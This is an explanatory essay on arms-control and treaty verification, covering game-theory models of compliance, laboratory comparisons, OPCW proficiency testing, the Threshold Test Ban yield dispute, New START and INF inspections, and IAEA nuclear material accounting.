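# How verification, graduated enforcement and transparency make international cooperation less fragile

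## Why do agreements between states break down?

States make agreements about weapons, trade, pollution, fisheries, disease and much else. Unlike contracts within a country, these agreements have no court or police force above the parties that can make them keep their promises. International relations scholars call this lack of a common government anarchy, a term that does not imply chaos. A treaty therefore lasts only as long as its parties find keeping it better than breaking it.

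Governments usually keep their word. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of economic cooperation among the rich market economies, cites the lawyer Louis Henkin's view that nearly all nations meet nearly all of their legal obligations, but warns against overstating this. Some agreements, however, are fragile, meaning that they tend to collapse after shocks they could have survived, such as a misread signal, a small violation or a change of government.

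Treaty designers have five main ways to make agreements less fragile. Shared measurement means agreeing on units, methods and tests so that the parties' results are comparable. Credible verification lets each party judge whether the others are keeping the rules. Proportionate enforcement matches the response to the offence, usually starting mild and becoming harsher if violations are serious or repeated. Redundancy provides several independent ways to do a job, so that one failure does not stop it. Mutual benefit means that every party is better off inside the agreement than outside it. People working in arms control, climate policy and laboratory science have tried some of these methods. Governments now face the question of which would work for advanced artificial intelligence, where other states can check few of the commitments made so far.

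### Promises that enforce themselves

States need to cooperate only when their interests partly conflict. When each country's preferred policy already suits the others, which Keohane calls harmony, no one has to promise anything. Treaties deal with the harder case, where each side would like the other to hold back while it carries on as before.

The standard model of that case is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. In Keohane's version, both get thirty days if neither confesses and a year if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

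Two rival states that have agreed to cap their missiles face a choice similar to the prisoners'. Each year, each state either keeps to the cap or secretly builds more missiles. The numbers below show how good the year is for state A, then for state B.

| | B keeps the cap | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a state gets by cheating while its rival complies (5). R is the reward for mutual compliance (3), P is the punishment for mutual cheating (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for complying while the other cheats (0). The prisoner's dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S. If the two states played only once, both would cheat and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both complied.

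States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats this year has to live with its rival's reaction in all the years after. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff next year. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for nine-tenths as much as the same payoff this year. Impatient governments have a low δ, as do governments that doubt the relationship will last, since a payoff that may never arrive is worth less.

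Suppose that both states follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the first violation, then never again. A state that keeps to the cap gets R every year, and the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

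δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the extra gain in the year of cheating. The bottom is the drop from that good year to the bad years that follow. With the payoffs in the table the condition is δ ≥ 2/4, or 0.5, so a government that values next year at least half as much as this one will keep the cap. (Keohane's own illustrative payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and they happen to give the same 0.5.)

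Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat every year, cheating every year remains the best reply, however patient they both are. Grim trigger is also harsher than the rules governments follow in practice, and under it a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Theorists use it mainly because the algebra is short. Keohane prefers to cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on "tit for tat", in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Axelrod found that this milder rule also sustains cooperation when the players value future rewards enough.

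### What slow detection does

The calculation so far assumes that the victim notices within the year. Military programmes can stay hidden for much longer than that. If the rival notices, and reacts, only after n years, the cheat collects T for n years before the punishment starts. The total from cheating becomes

T(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿP/(1 − δ),

and comparing it with R/(1 − δ) gives a new condition:

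δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With n = 1, this is the earlier condition. With n = 5, δ⁵ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.87. With n = 10, δ must be at least about 0.93.

A fairly patient government, with a δ of 0.8, values complying forever at 15. If its rival would detect cheating within a year, cheating is worth only 9, so the government complies. If detection would take five years, cheating is worth about 18.4, so it cheats. The government's character and the treaty's terms are the same in both cases. This government would still comply, by a small margin, if detection took three years, but would cheat if it took four.

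Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time, with what he calls a detection lag. Patience and speed enter his condition only through the product of a state's discount rate and the length of the lag, so halving the lag does as much for an agreement as halving the discount rate. Negotiators can do little about how far ahead a government looks, but they can shorten the lag, which is a good part of why arms control treaties devote so much effort to inspection. Fearon notes that with instant detection and response, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem. His lag includes the time to respond as well as the time to detect, so finding a violation within a month helps little if the other parties then take four years to agree on a response.

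The condition also has to hold for each party separately, so the party with the least to gain is the most likely to cheat. Fearon shows that between two states with equal costs of non-cooperation, an uneven deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. In the missile example, cutting one state's R from 3 to 2 raises the δ it needs from 0.5 to 0.75.

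Fearon also argues that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce. The treaties that exist therefore come mostly from cases in which governments already thought cheating was manageable, so a good compliance record among them is weaker evidence that treaty design works than it looks. Caring about the future makes an agreement easier to keep, but it can also delay signing, because states that care a lot about the future have more to gain by holding out for better terms.

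Neither condition includes the sucker's payoff, S, because both concern only whether a state would want to cheat on a partner that complies, and the partner's loss doesn't affect that. The loss does matter a great deal to the partner. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the same game to argue that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A country that loses some export sales to a cheat can retaliate next year, but one that discovers a secret arsenal five years late may be unable to. A government that fears this will refuse to sign even if its rival is honest.

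### Being honest and being able to show it

That last case, an honest state that cannot get others to believe it, is central to Keohane's account of why states build institutions. He borrows the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a "lemon" but buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car, owners of good cars decline to sell, and trades that would have suited both sides never happen. Governments discount each other's promises in the same way. More talk does not solve this, because a dishonest government can give the same assurances as an honest one. Keohane cites Thomas Schelling's point that a state wrongly suspected of planning a surprise attack cannot clear itself just by telling the truth. It needs some way to prove where its forces are.

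Transparency, monitoring and verification are different steps, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a town requires restaurants to keep their fridges below five degrees. A restaurant that posts its daily temperatures in the window is being transparent, because it makes information about its conduct available, whether or not anyone can check it. The posted figures are a declaration, the restaurant's own statement, and the cook may have invented them. An inspector monitors the restaurant by putting a sealed thermometer in the fridge and collecting the readings. The inspector then verifies compliance by comparing the readings with the rule, allowing for the half hour when the door stood open during a delivery, and deciding whether the restaurant has kept the rule.

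*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes the same distinction, defining monitoring as the means of obtaining information and verification as the whole process of gathering and analysing it to judge compliance. According to the handbook, verification should detect violations, deter them, and let honest states demonstrate that they comply. Where a violation would threaten another country's security, it must be detected early enough for other states to respond. This requirement corresponds to n in the second condition.

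Information also helps when nobody retaliates. Punishing a violator hurts the punisher too, so each government would rather leave it to another. The main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, allowed for retaliation, but by the time Keohane was writing, its members had used the provision only once, and ineffectively. A bad reputation, by contrast, harms only the violator, because other governments offer it worse terms next time, or none. But reputation also depends on other governments watching closely enough to know who broke the rules.

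### Six ways to fail

The model includes only one kind of breakdown, deliberate violation. Real agreements fail in several ways, and each of the five design features addresses one or two of them.

| Failure | How it ends an agreement | Feature meant to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed facts | The parties count differently, and each sincerely believes that the other is over the limit | Shared measurement |
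| Hidden cheating | One party gains for years before the others notice | Credible verification |
| False alarm | A party punishes a violation that never happened | Credible verification, with a chance to check a signal before anyone acts on it |
| Excessive reprisal | A minor breach draws so heavy a response that the offender has no reason to come back | Proportionate enforcement |
| Dependence on a single channel | The only sensor, inspectorate or diplomatic line fails, and nobody can tell who is complying | Redundancy |
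| Change in power or interest | A party comes to do better outside the agreement than inside it | Mutual benefit, up to a point |

The features overlap and can conflict. A system sensitive enough to detect every hidden violation will also raise alarms when nothing has happened, so better detection can mean more false alarms. Redundancy provides a backup when a sensor fails, and UNIDIR argues that layered sources also deter cheating. Information from several sources can together reveal what no single source shows, and a state considering cheating cannot be sure what information the others hold.

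The last row of the table is different in kind. If one state grows stronger, or elects a government with other aims, life without the treaty may no longer look bad to it. In the model, this raises its P. If P rises from 1 to 2, the δ it needs rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which a robust agreement can survive. If P reaches R, (T − R)/(T − P) equals 1, and no δ below 1 is enough, even if the other side detects every violation immediately. Good design can leave a margin between R and P by giving every party a real stake, and parties can renegotiate as circumstances change, which Fearon regards as a normal part of international life. But inspections and penalties cannot save an agreement that a party no longer wants if that party will accept the consequences of leaving. UNIDIR acknowledges that verification can do little to deter a state that does not care about getting caught.

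*The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that in the history of arms control, monitoring techniques keep improving because solved technical problems stay solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, is a clear example of such a breakdown. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), the United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran then increased its stockpile, enrichment level and number of centrifuges. By November 2020, the stockpile of enriched uranium was twelve times the agreed limit. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still had the unusual access the deal had given them, so outsiders could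 measure the excess.

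## How do rivals agree on what is being measured?

Inspectors could report how far Iran had exceeded its uranium limit because the nuclear deal set the limit in kilograms, and Iran and its critics agree on how to weigh uranium. Compliance with many other limits is harder to measure. A climate treaty needs a method for converting fuel burned into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a cap on the size of nuclear tests needs a way to estimate an explosion's power from thousands of kilometres away.

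Suppose a treaty allows each party 100.5 kilograms of some material. The owner's laboratory weighs the stock at 100.2 kilograms, which is within the limit, and the inspectors' laboratory weighs it at 100.8, which is over. If each laboratory could be off by half a kilogram, the two results are compatible, and neither settles whether the stock exceeds the limit. Until the parties know how accurate each laboratory is, they cannot tell whether the discrepancy reflects a violation or measurement error. Enforcement also has to wait, because a state sanctioned over a measurement it rejects will see itself as the injured party.

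### How laboratories compare themselves

Most countries have a national metrology institute, a laboratory that keeps the national standards for mass, length, time and other quantities. These institutes cooperate under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. In October 1999 their directors began signing a mutual recognition arrangement, so that each country would accept calibration certificates from the others' institutes.

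Recognition depends on key comparisons. To compare mass standards, for instance, one institute acts as pilot and sends the same weights to each participant in turn. Each participant measures them and reports a value with an uncertainty, usually a margin that it is 95 per cent confident contains the true value. No participant sees the others' results before submitting its own. The organisers then combine the results into a reference value, often an average that gives more weight to institutes with smaller uncertainties. Because the reference value comes from the participants' own measurements, no country has to accept a rival laboratory's result as the standard.

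An institute's degree of equivalence is its distance from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that distance. A common score puts the two into one number:

E = (lab value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U_lab and U_ref are the 95 per cent uncertainties, and a result passes if E lies between −1 and 1. If a laboratory reports 100.8 ± 0.5 and the reference value is 100.2 ± 0.4, the difference is 0.6 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.64. E is then 0.94, a narrow pass. (The formula assumes that the laboratory's own result did not go into the reference value. Organisers adjust it when it did.)

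A laboratory can fail by claiming too small an uncertainty. If the same laboratory had claimed an uncertainty of 0.3, the combined uncertainty would have been 0.5 and E would have been 1.2, so it would have failed with the same reading. Claiming a very large uncertainty makes passing easy, but it also shows every customer that the laboratory cannot do precise work. Even a good laboratory that states its uncertainty correctly will fall outside the range about one time in twenty, so a single failure is a reason to look for a fault but doesn't prove that there is one.

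Institutes also declare what they can measure, over what range and how precisely. According to the *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), experts from other institutes review these declarations and the quality systems behind them. BIPM publishes the declarations and comparison results in a free database. Regional comparisons let more institutes take part. Under BIPM guidance, organisers link these comparisons to the worldwide reference value without altering it. In exceptional cases, the specialists decide that no reference value is appropriate and report only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

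The arrangement began with 38 states and two international organisations, and by January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). The institutes still differ in quality, but the arrangement makes those differences public, so a government can rely on a foreign certificate without having to trust the foreign government.

### Chemical evidence that rivals will accept

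The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses outside laboratories to analyse samples. Many of them belong to armed forces or defence ministries, and a finding of nerve agent can amount to an accusation against a state. The stakes are therefore higher than in metrology, where scientists rarely care which way a result comes out.

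Laboratories qualify through blind proficiency tests. Organisers spike samples with chemicals relevant to the convention without telling participants which ones. The samples come with blanks, which are the same material with nothing added, and controls for comparison. Atas (2026), a conference presentation on the tests, describes a workload of six samples, with 15 days to analyse them and report the results.

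The 58th environmental test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, used seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas. OPCW (2026) gave an A to laboratories that identified all seven with sufficient supporting data and a B to those that did so for six. Laboratories that found more than they missed got a C, and those that found fewer than half got a D. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D.

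Laboratories get no credit for naming a chemical correctly unless they also supply enough evidence. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because its data were insufficient for every one. Missing one chemical lowers the result by one grade, whereas Atas lists reporting a chemical that isn't there as grounds for failing the whole test. The harsher penalty seems right, since in a real investigation such an error could lead investigators to accuse an innocent state of a chemical attack.

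Designated laboratories are eligible to receive real samples. To become one, a laboratory needs accreditation to the international standard for testing laboratories. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its three most recent ratings must be three As, or two As and a B. Once designated, it must normally take a test every calendar year. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 states as of 23 March 2026, up from the 22 in 18 states that OPCW (2019) counted.

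Four of the 29 laboratories were temporarily suspended. The OPCW sends no real samples to a laboratory while it is suspended. The laboratories with a C or D among their last three ratings were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Any laboratory that makes an error must also explain the cause and what it has done about it before it may enter the next test.

American, British, Chinese, Iranian and Russian laboratories all earned As in the 58th test. Rivals also help run the tests. For the 2026 test on biomedical samples, the OPCW assigned sample preparation to Britain's defence laboratory and part of the evaluation to a Chinese military laboratory (OPCW, 2025).

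When inspectors send samples away for analysis, the convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine them. The OPCW splits the material between them and adds blanks and controls. If both laboratories find a nerve agent in the sample and neither finds it in the blank, it is hard to argue that contamination or biased staff at one laboratory explains the result. If a laboratory misses the agent in a control, its failure to find any in the real sample is weak evidence that none was there. The inspected state may keep a portion of each sample for its own analysis. It can still dispute where the inspectors took the sample and who handled it on the way to the laboratories, which laboratory analysis can't settle.

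### Testing a chemical once

Proficiency tests cost governments money, and the security they provide is hard to price. In the chemicals trade, shared measurement saves money, because without it a company that sells a pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat the same toxicity study for several regulators.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, set up a system for mutual acceptance of data in 1981. A laboratory studies a chemical's safety using OECD test guidelines, of which there are about 150, and follows the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. National authorities inspect the laboratory. Regulators in the other participating countries must then accept the data, but each government draws its own conclusions about whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

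OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates the savings at more than €309 million a year. That figure covers all of the OECD's work on chemicals, of which mutual acceptance is a major part, although OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* credits the whole sum to mutual acceptance. An earlier OECD estimate, based on 2006–08 data, was a net €177 million a year. The OECD is valuing its own programme, so its figures are best read as a rough guide to the scale of the savings.

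Membership is better evidence that the system benefits its members. All 38 OECD members take part, and so do seven countries outside the organisation that had no duty to. A government that let its laboratories cut corners would risk losing the acceptance that its own exporters depend on. In repeated-game terms, a member would lose a lot by leaving and gain little by cheating. Security agreements provide weaker incentives of this kind, and sometimes one party would rather keep the measurement in dispute.

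### How big was the bomb?

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty went unratified for 16 years, but both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976. The United States checked Soviet tests with seismic stations outside the Soviet Union.

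Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude, m, from the size of the P waves, the fast waves that travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons, with a relation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

in which a and b come from past explosions of known yield. For the American relation these were US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. Beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is colder and more stable, and the waves get through much better. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

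If the magnitude is too high by a bias Δ, the estimate of log₁₀ Y is too high by Δ/b, so the estimated yield is too large by a factor of 10^(Δ/b). With a bias of 0.3 and a slope b of 0.75, the factor is 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of about 375 kilotons.

American officials had already seen that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields elsewhere. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, describe a 1965 test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, for which the formula gave 300. Even so, when the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates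 needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. The panel wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, but the smaller correction made false alarms more likely.

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the Nevada relation between yield (Y) and seismic magnitude (m) as log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95, so magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The equation gives very different yields for that magnitude depending on the correction applied.

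| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official US value set in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, the low end of the seismological estimates | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

Evidence that did not depend on P-wave size supported the larger correction. Surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, lose little energy to the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yield estimates three to four times as large as surface waves did. P-wave travel times separately pointed to a bias of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk.

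Conservatives gave the opposite account. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* calls the 1977 correction a political device that let the Carter administration avoid confronting Moscow, and claims that Soviet tests were soon at about double the limit again. The magnitudes did rise, from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 later. With the 0.45 correction, however, this is a rise from about 55 kilotons to near the limit. A correction of 0.2 would make legal tests appear to be at roughly double the limit. The Alaskan test had also revealed the problem more than a decade before Carter took office.

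Some doubt remained because Evernden and Marsh's own estimates for the five largest recent tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought small errors in the method were a more likely explanation than cheating, partly because the extra 25 kilotons would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage. Van der Vink and Paine concluded that the estimates for all Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit.

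That scatter also caused an argument. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might have been 300, treating the whole margin as room for cheating. But a 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more.

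Combining methods reduces random error. Two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within a factor of 1.5. Combining them does not correct a bias that pushes every estimate the same way. The direct way to correct such a bias is calibration, which here meant recording explosions of known yield at the Soviet test site.

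The treaty's negotiators had foreseen this. The original protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, but only once the treaty was ratified. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. But without ratification, the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements. The exchange took place in June 1988, after the executive branch had been accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for seven years.

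### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismometers with CORRTEX, a method of measuring a bomb's yield at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the device and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for larger tests in rock familiar to American testers. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device can shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

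In 1988 the two governments exploded one device in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and scientists from both countries measured both explosions on site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the aim was to compare methods so that the two sides could agree on a verification protocol and ratify the treaty.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because press reports put the CORRTEX readings at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had registered 140, within it. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. It may well have, since a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 will sometimes put a legal test slightly over the limit. American officials had been less generous about Soviet tests. *Regional seismic recordings of the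 Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used four stations within 750 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk explosion and estimated its yield at 118 kilotons. The estimate relied on waves that travel through the crust, above the hot rock that weakens Nevada's P waves.

The experiment showed that each side could let the other's scientists and instruments close to a nuclear test, and it gave them a method that both would accept. On the day of the second test, the White House said that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments did not show that CORRTEX was better than well-calibrated seismology. When a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests in 1989, van der Vink and Paine matched four of them with crustal waves recorded in Norway, and all four agreed to within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. Four tests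 is a small sample, and the US government refused to release data that would have added six more.

Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was mostly political. CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because it needs a hole dug in advance, so years of negotiating over it brought a complete test ban no closer. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But they quote a former Pentagon official, an opponent of the ban, who wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the method's limitations as virtues because negotiating over it would not bring a ban closer. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI verification can learn from nuclear weapons, Panda and McKeon (2026) also hold that the main obstacles to robust verification have been political.

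In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new protocols providing for on-site measurement of larger tests. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

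## How do arms inspectors check a state's declarations?

For most weapons and materials, inspectors start from the owner's declaration and look for places where it is false. They start there because, although seismometers on another continent can record an underground nuclear test, no instrument abroad can count the warheads under a missile's nose cone or weigh the plutonium in a storeroom.

Writers who draw on nuclear history often treat safeguards and arms control as the same job, as Panda and McKeon complain. In safeguards, an international agency checks that nuclear material in a country's power stations and laboratories does not go into bombs. Most of the countries it inspects have promised to have no nuclear weapons, so one bomb's worth of missing material is a serious matter. In arms control, rivals that openly own nuclear weapons send their own inspectors to check that the other side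 has no more than agreed. A few extra warheads among 1,500 change little, so these inspectors can rely on spot checks that would be too loose for safeguards.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, was in force from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

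Under New START, the United States and Russia updated a shared database every six months with the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could read. Each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile between declared sites, and to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that these rules made it harder to add hidden missiles to the force. A single missile with the wrong number would be enough evidence of a violation, so inspectors did not have to find a secret arsenal. Both sides could also check by satellite, and neither was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites (U.S. State Department, 2010).

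Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Eight, known as Type Two, covered places such as storage depots and repair shops. The other ten, known as Type One, covered bases with deployed weapons. After arriving in the country, the inspectors named the base they wanted to see. Within an hour, the host had to stop moving missiles, and any container large enough to hide one, off the base. At the base, the host gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose a missile only after receiving this list. If it was in a silo, they used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they had come to the right one.

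Once the inspectors had checked that the room held no spare front section, the host's technicians could prepare the front of the missile out of sight. The technicians could also put covers over the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The covers hid the design of the cones but had to leave their number obvious. The inspectors counted the cones and compared the result with the list.

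If the host said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could have it tested with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons. Two readings at least 50 metres from the missile's front section gave an average background count, B. Two readings close to the object gave a second average, and the object passed if this was no higher than

B + 4√B.

With a background of 100 neutron counts, an object could read up to 140 and still pass. Counts vary at random, and the difference between the object's average count and the background average has a standard deviation of about the square root of the background, or 10 counts in this case. The limit was therefore four standard deviations above background. A harmless object would exceed it by chance only about once in 30,000 tests, so a failed test would have been hard to dismiss as bad luck.

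By early 2021 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The pandemic had halted inspections in April 2020, about nine years after they began. The two sides could make 36 a year between them, or 324 in nine years, so they had used almost all the inspections available.

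The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead even though some could carry 16 or more. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors counting the actual weapons on them would have found none.

### What can ten inspections prove?

Neither side ever counted the other's whole force. Each declared its total, and inspectors checked one missile at a time.

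Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 20 of them. A missile chosen at random has a 380/400, or 95 per cent, chance of matching its declaration. If inspectors make ten inspections a year, the chance that every missile they check matches is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. They therefore have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads in a year.

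| Overloaded missiles, out of 400 | Chance of finding at least one in a year (10 inspections) | In three years (30 inspections) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 31% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% |
| 60 | 80% | 99% |

The violations that inspectors are most likely to miss are also the least useful to the state committing them. Loading two extra warheads on each of five missiles would add ten to a force of 1,550, a small gain for risking the treaty. Doing the same to 60 missiles would add 120 warheads, but inspectors would probably find out within a year.

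The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much detection is enough. Let q be the chance of detection in each year, and suppose that detection ends cooperation for good. The value of cheating, V, is this year's temptation payoff plus the discounted value of what follows, which is either another year of undetected cheating or permanent punishment:

V = T + δ[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − δ)].

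With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and a δ of 0.8, complying is worth 15. Cheating is worth less than that if q, the chance that inspectors detect a violation in a given year, is above 0.25. At a q of 0.4, for example, cheating is worth about 12.7. Inspectors who would probably miss a violation in any given year can therefore still make cheating worse than complying, as long as the other side responds once they find it.

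This only works if a cheating state cannot predict the inspectors' choice or hide violations after it is made. The host therefore had to state each missile's load before learning which one the inspectors wanted, and movement had to stop soon after they named the base. In practice, inspectors chose a base first rather than drawing from all 400 missiles at once. Satellite images might help them find violations more often than random choice would, but predictable habits would make them find fewer. A missile at a secret site cannot be sampled, however many inspections the treaty allows.

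### Watching a factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under a complete ban, inspectors have no permitted stock to count, but they must be able to tell a banned missile from a legal one. The Soviet SS-20 was banned, while the longer-range SS-25 was legal. The two had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

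The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and was still assembling SS-25s there. The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors outside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a former missile-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and neither team could go inside the plant it monitored. At Votkinsk, the Americans weighed and measured railcars large enough to carry a banned missile. They could also scan the missile inside its canister and, eight times a year, have a canister opened.

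The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes a dispute in March 1990 over whether CargoScan, the Americans' huge X-ray machine, was ready for use. Most of the work was uneventful. The Congressional Research Service quotes an inspector at Votkinsk who remembered months going by without a missile to inspect. New START did away with the permanent teams of inspectors at the gates. By then Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and Washington worried less about hidden stockpiles.

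Gate inspectors could catch new SS-20s but not those already in the field. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the two missiles produced different patterns of neutrons outside the canister.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union developed a radiation test for missiles. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured missiles at one base for each missile type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

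Three similar warheads would give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so a 50 per cent margin allowed for ordinary variation without letting the readings for the two types overlap. A cheat might have tried to shield the extra warheads, but the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings. The detector, designed by the American weapons laboratory Sandia, was approved again for START and New START. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors used it under those treaties to check whether an object was nuclear at all.

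### Keeping track of civilian material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, does the safeguards job. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to it. The core of the system is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

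If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 520. If a stocktake finds 518, two kilograms are unaccounted for.

When inspectors compare a plant's records with the nuclear material they measure, the difference is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks in pipes. This hardly matters in a small plant, but in one that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms.

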